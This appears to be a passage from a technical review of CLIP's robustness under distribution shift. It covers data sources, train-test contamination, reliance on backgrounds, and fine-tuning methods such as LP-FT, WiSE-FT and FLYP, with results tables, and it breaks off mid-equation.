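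No pre-training data source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2, which was built to imitate the original ImageNet, all six sources produced the same line relating accuracy on the two datasets.

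Mixing two data sources did not make CLIP more robust than training on the better source alone. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION were compared by the line relating their accuracy under distribution shift to their in-distribution accuracy. This line lay between the lines for 15 million pairs from either source alone, and it moved smoothly from one to the other as the proportions changed. Doubling the mixture to 30 million pairs barely moved the line. Averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model also gave results on the mixture's line, so an engineer can estimate the robustness of a planned mixture from existing models without training a new one.

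Nguyen and colleagues conclude that mixing data sources dilutes the robustness of the best one. This is true for any one shift, but a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect may still prefer a mixture, because the best source for sketches is not the best for household objects at odd angles. The experiments also show that "diverse data" is too vague an explanation, because a source helps when it contains something relevant to the particular test. Researchers then tried to find out what that relevant content is.

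### Near-copies of the test images

OpenAI had found that copies of test images in the training data hardly affected CLIP's accuracy, but it hadn't retrained the model without them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did so with LAION-400M in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They found near-copies of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified about 35% of sketches correctly when they had no close match in LAION, and up to 69% when they had a duplicate there.

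The team then deleted the similar images and retrained. They measured the similarity s of two pictures by the cosine between their embeddings from an existing CLIP model. For each test image t, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image x that was closer to t than that photograph:

$$
s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)
$$

One study deleted images from LAION until it was no closer to a given test set than ImageNet was. It started with a deduplicated version of LAION, about 200 million images, plus ImageNet's training set. For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million images, and the accuracy of a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. For each of the photographic test sets, it removed fewer than 400,000 images and hardly affected accuracy.

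The model trained without close matches to the sketches still scored 68.3% on ImageNet. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with that accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the model kept 30 points of effective robustness. Near-copies in the training data helped, but most of the advantage came from something else.

### Removing a whole style

The pruning left many other drawings in the data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues said so in 2023, and doubted that anyone could define a style clearly enough to remove it, since it is unclear, for example, whether a tattoo counts as a sketch. Several of them tried anyway in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The team labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand. They counted pictures that kept fine texture as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions,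 and the rest as ambiguous. They then trained classifiers on these labels, aiming for 98% precision, and obtained 57 million natural images, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions.

They trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on LAION-Natural and compared it with models trained on other datasets of the same size. Two of these datasets had renditions in place of some of the natural images, and a third was a random sample of LAION. The table shows average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

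| Training set (57 million images each) | Natural test sets (%) | Rendition test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. This comparison measures the effect of renditions better than the one with random LAION, which also has many more ambiguous images. More data didn't narrow the relative gap between natural images and random LAION: at every size from 4 to 57 million images, the model trained on natural images was only about 0.4 times as accurate on most rendition tests. The classifiers were not perfect, so LAION-Natural probably still contains some renditions,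 and a model trained on a perfectly clean set might score even lower on these tests.

However, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about as much effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION on the photographic shifts ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Drawings in the training data therefore explain CLIP's robustness to drawings but not to unusual photographs.

The 2023 experiment found a small loss on sketches and the 2024 experiment found a large one, but they removed different training images. For a test sketch of a dog, the 2023 rule deleted training images that closely resembled it, which are mostly other sketches of dogs, and kept sketches of cats and chairs. The 2024 filter removed sketches of every subject. The 2024 paper calls near-copies of test images "sample contamination" and images in the test set's style, whatever their subject, "domain contamination". The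 2024 team ran its strict classifiers on the dataset that the 2023 study had pruned for all six test sets. At least 6.4% of its 187 million images were still renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning. The 2023 experiment had removed most of the sample contamination but left most of the domain contamination.

In 2023 the team took the remaining 30 points as a sign that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features. The 2024 results suggest that much of this was generalization from some drawings to others. Photographs still helped somewhat, since when Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions step by step, models that had started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

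### New styles and new combinations

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP can combine a known style with a known object, for example whether training on sketches of cats helps it recognise sketches of dogs. They used DomainNet, which has pictures of the same classes in several styles: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles. They divided the classes into two groups and always tested on one group in one style, but let the model choose among all the classes. Every training set was about the same size and included photographs of all the classes, while the other images varied. The table shows the results when the test images were sketches.

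| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the tested classes (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of the other group of classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes that are not among the possible answers | 27.1 |
| All four other styles | 30.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of the other group | 28.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9 |
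| Four other styles, and sketches of both groups | 44.3 |

With four other styles in the training data, the model gained more than 10 points on a style it had never seen, so CLIP does generalise to new styles to some extent. It remained 14 points below a model that had also seen sketches of the tested classes. Adding sketches of the other group of classes slightly lowered accuracy, probably because the model learned the shortcut that anything drawn as a sketch belongs to a class it has seen sketched. Adding sketches of classes outside the list of possible answers made this shortcut useless and raised accuracy by 8 to 9 points.

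This may explain why the 2023 pruning reduced accuracy so little. Kempf and colleagues liken the pruned LAION, which still contains many styles and many other sketches, to their own diverse training sets. They think combining known styles with known objects could be the main reason for the sustained accuracy, but say further analysis is needed to exclude other causes. Their largest training sets had about 10 million images, a small fraction of LAION.

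Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same kinds of mixture. Like CLIP, the classifiers became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP was consistently better. This is some evidence against Fang and colleagues' view that language makes no direct difference. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions may be the reason, though they didn't test this.

The doodles were an exception. A model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of half the classes recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles from the other classes. The team first suspected the captions, half of which named the style. A model can match such captions by placing all doodles in their own region, and the doodle embeddings did lie apart from the others. Training with captions that never mention the style moved the doodles among the other images, but accuracy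 on the classes without training doodles was then only 0.7%, so bringing the final embeddings together didn't solve the problem.

The team therefore looked at earlier layers. They compared the activations for each class across styles, then identified the neurons that most affected the model's output and the connections leading into them. By each measure, the model processed the other styles more like one another than like doodles. For example, the networks of important neurons had a similarity of 0.218 between doodles and the other styles, and 0.268 among the other styles. Their explanation is that the model learned a separate procedure for doodles, which worked for the classes it had seen as doodles in training but couldn't use what the model had learned about the remaining classes from photographs and paintings.

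Sketches and clip art fit this account. Adding styles to the training data increased the overlap between different styles' most important features in the final embedding by about 7 points for clip art and 4 for sketches. These are correlations, though, and the failure concerns a single style. The study did not test whether making a model share more of its processing raises its accuracy.

Crabbé and colleagues looked for a general sign of robustness in the image encoder's output. In most robust zero-shot models, a few output values were far larger than the rest. Models trained only on ImageNet or ImageNet-Captions had no outliers. But CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet had none either, and they kept part of their robustness, so a model can be fairly robust without outliers.

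### Little gain on synthetic distortions

If CLIP is robust mainly to the kinds of image it has seen, its advantage should be smaller on artificially damaged images, which are rarer on the web than drawings. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared zero-shot CLIP with ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture and confirmed CLIP's advantage on natural shifts. With a ResNet-50, CLIP scored 60.5% on ImageNet-R and the classifier 35.1%, although CLIP was 16 points worse on ImageNet itself.

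They found no such advantage on ImageNet-C or on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures of photographs with those of paintings. CLIP was less accurate than the matching classifiers, and its effective robustness was comparable to theirs. The team reports an average drop of 11.8%, but this figure includes deliberate attacks, so it can't be used as an estimate for corruptions.

They suspect that such images were missing from CLIP's training data. That can't be the full explanation for every CLIP model, since LAION-C reports that images with similar corruptions were easy to find in LAION. Perhaps there were too few of them, or their captions seldom described the corrupted object. Repeating the LAION-Natural experiment with corrupted images instead of renditions could settle this.

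In the pilot study, Wang and colleagues also tested for overlap between CLIP's training data and the test images. OpenAI's data is private, so they compared the test images with YFCC100M, a public collection that overlaps with it, and removed test images with close matches. Accuracy then fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet. They conclude that overlap explains at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. But test images with close matches may be easier for other reasons, such as showing common objects from common angles. Retraining without the matches, as in the 2023 pruning study, avoids this problem.

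### Reliance on backgrounds

Web data can also teach a model misleading regularities. Most photographs of polar bears show snow, so a model can learn to recognise the snow instead of the bear. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to measure this. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M on the photographs and kept the 45 animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. Each animal's "easy" group shows it on the background with the highest accuracy, and its "hard" group shows it on the one with the lowest. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

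Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group. The table shows accuracy with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. DataComp and DFN are web collections that their developers filtered more carefully than LAION.

| Image encoder | Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
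| ViT-B/16 | DataComp-1B | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

Training ViT-B/16 on five times as much LAION data barely changed the drop, while larger encoders and better-filtered data reduced it. Wang and colleagues conclude that more data alone can't correct such biases, because the added images share them. The smaller drop overstates the benefit of filtering, because most of it comes from the DataComp model making fewer mistakes on every background. With ViT-L/14, the error rate on the hard group is about 1.9 times that on the easy group for both LAION-2B and DataComp.

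ImageNet classifiers were more robust than CLIP on this test, the reverse of the usual result. But Wang and colleagues chose the animals and backgrounds based on a CLIP model's failures, so the comparison favours other kinds of model. ImageNet-A has the same problem. They intended this bias, to expose what CLIP in particular gets wrong.

The drop may also not come entirely from reliance on backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that accuracy on CounterAnimal also reflects confusion between similar classes. The animal can also look different in different surroundings. The ViT-B/32 recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees, but a vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched.

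Waterbirds places the same birds on different backgrounds, which avoids both changes in pose and the selection of images by CLIP's failures. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% on land. For land birds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues cut out the objects in each image and classified them separately, which improved accuracy on Waterbirds, CounterAnimal and three similar test sets. One of their two methods for choosing a cut-out uses the correct label, so its results show the potential gain from ignoring the background rather than the gain a user would get.

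CLIP therefore does rely on backgrounds, but not clearly more than other models do. *From What to How* (2025) tested how well models separate images of a class from distractors that only share a feature with it. It found CLIP more robust to these misleading features than linear classifiers, but much worse when a class name had two meanings or the image contained misleading text.

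## Why does fine-tuning make embeddings less robust?

Much of CLIP's robustness to drawings comes from drawings in its training data. Plain fine-tuning on ImageNet trains the model further on photographs, which makes it better at those and worse at much else. In tests by Suzuki and colleagues, it raised ImageNet accuracy by 13 points but lowered accuracy by about 4 points on the shifted variants, which show the same classes in new styles, and by about 30 points on the ten other datasets, which cover other classes. The average for the shifted variants includes a gain on ImageNet-V2. Without that set, the average fell by 7 points, still much less than the drop on the other datasets.

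Part of the difference comes from the classification method. For ImageNet's classes, the model uses a classification layer, or head, that was trained together with the image encoder. For other classes, image embeddings are compared with text embeddings, which were not updated to match the changes that fine-tuning made to the image embeddings.

Fine-tuning on ImageNet also does little to preserve distinctions that its labels don't use. Accuracy at identifying car models fell from 64.7% to 10.8%, and at identifying dishes of food from 88.5% to 37.3%. On Caltech-101, a set of mostly everyday objects, it fell only from 88.0% to 78.8%. Fine-tuning on wildlife-camera or satellite images raised OOD scores but also reduced average accuracy on the ten other datasets, to 50.2% and 44.6% respectively.

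### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known explanation. Fine-tuning usually starts with a pre-trained encoder and a new head with random weights. The head's first predictions are mostly wrong, and the large errors cause large updates to the encoder, so its features change while the head is still learning to classify them. The features change most for images like the training images and less for images unlike them, such as sketches when the training images are photos. The final head fits the changed features, so it misclassifies a sketch whose features have changed less.

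Kumar and colleagues proved this for a model with two linear layers. A matrix B turns the input x into features, and the head v turns the features into a prediction, v·Bx. For one training example with the correct answer y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

$$
\nabla_B\,(v\cdot Bx-y)^2 = 2\,(v\cdot Bx-y)\,v\,x^{\top}
$$

A larger error gives a larger update to B. Every update also contains the training input x as a factor, so fine-tuning never changes the features Bu of an input u that is orthogonal to all the training inputs.

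A small invented example shows the damage. Each input has two numbers, and the encoder computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. The correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pre-training has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so multiplying the feature by a head of v = 2 would give the correct answer for every input. The only training input is (1, 0), and the shifted test input is (0, 1). The correct answer for both is 2.

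Linear probing trains the head and freezes the encoder. It finds v = 2 from the training example and gets the shifted test right too. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together but never b₂, because the second number in the training input is zero. If it starts from v = 0 and takes very small steps, the two weights change at the rates

$$
\frac{dv}{dt}=2\,(2-v\,b_1)\,b_1,\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt}=2\,(2-v\,b_1)\,v
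$$

Therefore v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, and b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1. Training stops when v·b₁ = 2, which gives v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The model is right on the training input, but on (0, 1) it predicts 1.25 × 1 = 1.25 instead of 2. This error arises because training also increased the encoder weight b₁, which affects only the kind of input in the training data, and so stopped before the head weight v reached 2.

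Stopping early wouldn't help, because the head rises from 0 to 1.25 and never reaches 2, so the shifted prediction is too low throughout training. The example also suggests why fine-tuning hurts performance on other tasks so much. A text prompt acts as a head that isn't retrained. It suits a feature of 1 for the input (1, 0), but after fine-tuning that feature is 1.60.

The general theorem gives a lower bound on fine-tuning's OOD error that holds throughout training. The bound depends on how far the initial head v₀ is from the ideal head v*, measured as φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|. As the pre-trained features approach perfection, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. With imperfect features, fine-tuning fits the ID data better, because linear probing can't correct the encoder. The proof assumes that the shifted data contains directions absent from the training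 data, which is a much cleaner separation than that between photographs and sketches.

### Linear probing, then fine-tuning

In the example, the remedy is to start fine-tuning from the head that linear probing found, v = 2. The training error is then already zero, so the weights don't change. Real features are imperfect, so fine-tuning still changes the encoder, but there is less error to correct. Kumar and colleagues call this two-step method LP-FT. Their proof that it avoids the OOD error covers only perfect features, where linear probing alone would do as well, and they tested imperfect features by experiment.

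The team tested ten distribution shifts, using a CLIP ViT-B/16 for the four ImageNet variants and ResNet-50 encoders, some pre-trained on images alone, for the other six.

| Method | Average ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Several other results fit the theory. Choosing the learning rate and stopping point by OOD accuracy, which a real user couldn't do, raised fine-tuning to only 61.3%, still below linear probing's 67.1%. Fine-tuning did better when the shift was small or the pre-trained encoder was weaker, which is consistent with the theory. On CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of CIFAR-10, it scored 92.3% against 82.7% for linear probing. On a shift between animal subtypes, with a weaker encoder, it scored 71% against 66%.

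The most direct test gave weaker support. On the same animal task, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small for a theory in which the features of shifted data do not move. LP-FT moved both by about 0.001.

In the 2025 comparison by Suzuki and colleagues, LP-FT reached 81.7% on ImageNet and 60.3% on the shifted variants, beating plain fine-tuning on both and the original CLIP on the variants. Its accuracy on other tasks was 51.0%, so it avoided about half of the 30-point loss. LP-FT helped much less on the wildlife cameras, where it scored 34.7 OOD and 51.6% on other tasks, compared with 35.0 and 50.2% for plain fine-tuning.

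Linear probing doesn't always beat full fine-tuning on shifted data. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven methods across six training domains and found that linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy (61%) and full fine-tuning the highest (73%). The domains included infographics and doodles, and the pre-trained features may have suited such images poorly. If so, the theory also favours full fine-tuning.

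### Losses without a random head

A random head can't have caused the 4-point OOD loss at the start of this section. Suzuki and colleagues' ImageNet results for plain fine-tuning and LP-FT match, to the decimal, the earlier ones from Goyal, Kumar and colleagues' *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022), so the two papers count as one measurement. Goyal and colleagues started plain fine-tuning from a head made of the class names' text embeddings. This head classifies 68% of ImageNet correctly before fine-tuning. Its remaining errors still change the encoder during training, so feature distortion could explain some of the loss, but the theory doesn't quantify how much.

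*Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) compared three starting heads under the same training procedure. The table shows these results alongside those from the other two teams. Each figure is the average accuracy on ImageNet-V2, -R, -A and -Sketch for a CLIP ViT-B/16 adapted to ImageNet. The LP-FT figure in the first column is back-calculated from the ten-test average.

| Method | Kumar and colleagues (%) | Goyal and colleagues (%) | Nam and colleagues (%) |
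|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, text prompts | – | 59.5 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 58.1 | 58.5 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuning from a random or zero head | 48.1 | – | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuning from a text head | – | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| LP-FT | 60.6 | 60.9 | 53.3 |

The fine-tuned models all reached between 81% and 83% on ImageNet, so in-distribution accuracy doesn't explain the differences in robustness. In the one controlled comparison, a head initialized from text embeddings beat one initialized to zero by only 1.5 points. Two teams found that LP-FT (linear probing followed by fine-tuning) was the best method, while a third found it was the worst.

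A likely reason for the disagreement is that Nam and colleagues' linear probe was about 4 points less accurate on the variants than the other two, so their LP-FT started from a less robust head. They also used one learning rate for every starting head, while Goyal and colleagues tried several and chose the one with the best ID accuracy. LP-FT may therefore need a good probe and careful tuning to work.

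Linear probing also shows that a model can lose robustness while its encoder stays unchanged. Nam and colleagues trained a linear probe on DomainNet's photographs and tested it on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. The probe averaged 47.5%, compared with 58.3% for text prompts on the same frozen encoder and 54.7% for full fine-tuning from a text head. A head learned from photographs alone can apparently pick up cues that fail on drawings. Feature distortion can't explain the probe's lower score, because that theory treats linear probing as the robust alternative to full fine-tuning.

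*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) suggests a second cause, simplicity bias, that might fill this gap. This is a network's tendency to rely on the easiest cue that separates the training classes, such as a background colour, and to neglect more complex ones. The paper adds measures against this bias to LP-FT, such as averaging several classifiers that rely on different features so that no single simple cue dominates.

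Nam and colleagues also repeated the measurement of how far features move, using three sizes of CLIP. On ImageNet, fine-tuning moved the features of ID and shifted images by similar amounts. On DomainNet, it moved the features of shifted images more, which is the opposite of the prediction. LP-FT reduced the movement, as predicted, but in their experiments this didn't make the model more accurate on shifted data. The theory's central prediction therefore failed for CLIP, though the theory may still describe what happens in some networks.

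### Robustness during training

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data to see when it disappeared. They mostly studied Big Transfer models, which are ResNets pre-trained on labelled images, including a Google collection of 300 million. Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Models that started from random weights never reached a comparable peak.

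Effective robustness could fall even while ID and OOD accuracy both rose, because OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the trend line predicted. Fine-tuning harms CLIP more on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, where accuracy itself falls. Nam and colleagues found that higher learning rates and longer training both raised CLIP's ID accuracy but lowered its OOD accuracy.

Andreassen and colleagues also found that every ordinary classifier in their comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. At its peak effective robustness, the best pre-trained model got 10% of these images right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. By the end of fine-tuning, the pre-trained model's pattern of right and wrong answers resembled that of ordinary classifiers. The team inspected the 237 images that only the robust model had classified correctly and found no common feature.

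Forgetting the old task could explain the lost robustness, but a model can also lose robustness when it retains most of its accuracy on that task. When a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the training kept that accuracy at 63% but preserved no additional effective robustness. Starting from the pre-trained head, with CIFAR-10's classes mapped to ImageNet's, made no significant difference either. This last result may not contradict the case for a good starting head, because the shifted test set was CIFAR-10.1, which is so close to CIFAR-10 that feature distortion should do little harm there.

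### A weaker link between images and text

In place of feature distortion, Nam and colleagues propose that fine-tuning weakens the connection between CLIP's two encoders. They measure this with an "energy gap", the average squared change in the similarity of an image x and a text t:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\big(f_{\text{tuned}}(x)\cdot g(t)-f_{\text{pre}}(x)\cdot g(t)\big)^2\Big]
$$

Here f is the image encoder before or after fine-tuning, and g is the unchanged text encoder. The texts are 10,000 random strings of eight tokens, so the measure isn't tied to particular classes. Across several fine-tuning methods, models with a smaller gap kept more of their accuracy under distribution shift.

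That is only a correlation, but the team also added the gap to the training loss as a penalty. Average accuracy on the four ImageNet variants rose from 57.1% to 62.7%, with a small gain on ImageNet itself. A more common penalty, which keeps the model's class predictions close to those of the original CLIP, reached 59.6%. Both ways of staying close to the original model therefore helped, and preserving similarity to arbitrary text seems especially useful.

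Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give more direct evidence of what happens to the link. They followed six CLIP-style models through fine-tuning. One of their tests was whether a model could match a photograph to a description that omits the class name, such as a list of a bird's markings. One model, fine-tuned on the names of 200 bird species, at first improved on species outside its training data, from about 13.9% to a peak of roughly 16% to 18%. It had lost nearly all of that gain by the time it was best at naming the species it was trained on.

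Onda and colleagues examined one such decline by comparing similarities before and after fine-tuning. The images had become more similar to the correct description, but even more similar to a wrong one, so the margin between the two descriptions shrank. The image embeddings alone still separated the classes well, so the model had kept much of the visual information, but text had become a less reliable way to access it. This is a single case, but it fits the large losses on other tasks, where the tester has only text embeddings to work with.

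The training labels may weaken the link. Han, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Anchor-based Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language Models*, argue that class names describe images much less fully than the captions CLIP learned from. A caption might mention a dog's colour, its posture and the beach behind it, but fine-tuning on class names rewards the model only for "dog". The embeddings of all the images in a class then collapse towards one point, losing distinctions that other tasks need. To counter this, Han and colleagues add generated captions and web image–text pairs to the fine-tuning data. In tests by Suzuki and colleagues, accuracy on other tasks was 55.6% with this method, compared with 49.5% for contrastive fine-tuning on class names alone. However, the web pairs resemble CLIP's original training data, so the gain could come from further training on similar data as well as from richer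 descriptions.

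## Which fine-tuning methods keep the robustness?

Most methods that protect CLIP's robustness limit how far fine-tuning can move the model from its pre-trained state. They do this through the weights, the training objective, or the number of trainable parameters. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning is an exception, since it only improves the starting point. Averaging old and new weights accounts for much of the benefit, even in methods with other names.

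### Averaging the weights

The simplest method begins after fine-tuning has finished. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* as WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It averages each weight of the pre-trained model with the same weight of the fine-tuned model. If θ₀ stands for the pre-trained weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights and α for a mixing coefficient between 0 and 1, the new weights are

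$$
\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1
$$

The weights include the classification head, which for the pre-trained model is made up of the text embeddings of the class prompts. The method therefore needs a pre-trained model that can already classify the images. The result is a single model of the original size, so it runs just as fast.

Wortsman and colleagues measured accuracy along the whole path between the two models. The table shows percent accuracy at five points on that path for a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet.

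| α | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pre-trained) | 68.3 | 61.9 | 48.2 | 77.6 | 49.8 | 53.0 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 69.9 | 53.1 | 80.1 | 54.6 | 57.4 | 63.0 |
| 0.5 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| 0.75 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 51.8 | 73.9 | 46.0 | 54.3 | 59.8 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3 | 70.9 | 46.3 | 65.6 | 36.7 | 49.6 | 53.8 |

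At α = 0.5, the averaged model beats both models it combines on all six test sets. Moving the first quarter of the way from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one gains 9.5 of the 13 points that fine-tuning adds on ImageNet, and it raises the score on every shifted test set. Moving the last quarter lowers the shifted average by 6 points and also lowers the score on ImageNet, the task the model was tuned on, by 1.3.

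### Why the middle can beat both ends

The benefit of averaging is easiest to explain when fine-tuning changes only the head. Both models then compute the same image embedding, so averaging their heads is the same as averaging their class scores. An average of two classifiers does well if they make different mistakes and the one that is wrong tends to be less confident. For example, suppose that for a sketch of a dog the pre-trained model scores "dog" 26 and "fox" 22, while the fine-tuned model scores them 23 and 24. The averages are 24.5 for "dog" and 23 for "fox", so the averaged model correctly chooses "dog".

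Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The two classifiers often gave different predictions. The fine-tuned one had the larger gap between its top two scores on ImageNet, while the pre-trained one had the larger gap under distribution shift. When their predictions differed on shifted images, the average more often matched the pre-trained model, except on ImageNet-V2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

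When fine-tuning changes the whole network, the class scores are no longer a linear function of the weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts usually gives a model no better than chance. But earlier research found that when two models are fine-tuned from the same starting weights, the error stays low all along the straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues observed something similar between a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version. At every mixing weight α, the combined model's accuracy was at least the weighted average of the two models' accuracies. One conjecture is that the middle of the line lies closer than its ends to the centre of a region of low error. However, that conjecture came from models fine-tuned on the same data, and Wortsman and colleagues leave open how error on ImageNet and error on shifted images are related along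 the line.

Near-linearity is an incomplete explanation of why averaging the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights helps. If fine-tuning changed the weights so little that the network was nearly linear between the two models, averaging their weights would be equivalent to averaging their outputs. Averaging the outputs does give similar gains, at twice the computation. However, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two methods produce different embeddings. It uses an index of geometric similarity on which 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. Similarity to the pre-trained embeddings was 0.40 after plain fine-tuning, 0.67 after averaging the two models' embeddings, and 0.83 after averaging their weights. In a nearly linear network, the last two figures would be about the same.

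### Model soups

A model soup averages several models that were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights with different training settings. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) compares WiSE-FT with a soup of CLIP ViT-B/32 models whose parameter count corresponds to 72 models. The soup was more accurate on ImageNet (80.0% against 76.6%) but slightly less accurate on the five shifted sets (51.6% against 52.4%). On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, it scored 2 to 3 points below the pre-trained model.

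A likely reason is that all the models in the soup have moved away from the pre-trained weights in a similar way. Averaging them removes their individual differences but keeps the shared change, which harms accuracy on renditions. Model Stock, a related method, includes the pre-trained weights in the average. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven methods on ViT-B/16, and Model Stock ranked first on ImageNet, with 84.1%, and sixth on the variants.

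### Keeping the contrastive loss

FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), from Goyal and colleagues, turns each label into a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" and continues to train both encoders with CLIP's contrastive loss. The final classifier again consists of text embeddings, so the model needs no separate head.

When two images in a batch share a class, this loss treats a prompt for the correct class as a wrong answer. In pre-training nearly every text in a batch is different, but in a random batch of 512 ImageNet images, about 40% share their class with another image in the batch. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem with a loss that allows several correct texts per image.

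In a ViT-B/16 comparison, FLYP improved on plain fine-tuning but kept less robustness than WiSE-FT. FLYP with weight averaging had the best ImageNet accuracy of the four methods.

| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average on five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 80.7 | 52.8 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| FLYP with weight averaging | 82.9 | 63.1 |

After weight averaging, FLYP's objective adds about a point on ImageNet and almost nothing to the average across shifted datasets. But on other tasks, FLYP scored about 14 points higher than plain fine-tuning in tests by Suzuki and colleagues.

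ARF (anchor-based robust fine-tuning), from Han and colleagues, adds generated captions and web image–text pairs to the fine-tuning data. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues found that ARF and FLYP both scored 82.7% on ImageNet, but ARF averaged 62.6% on four ImageNet variants, compared with 60.6% for FLYP. More than half of the difference came from ImageNet-R, which would make sense if the web pairs include paintings and cartoons, which are rare in ImageNet.

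### Penalising changes to the embeddings

Another approach adds a penalty to the training loss for moving an image's embedding away from where the pre-trained model put it:

$$
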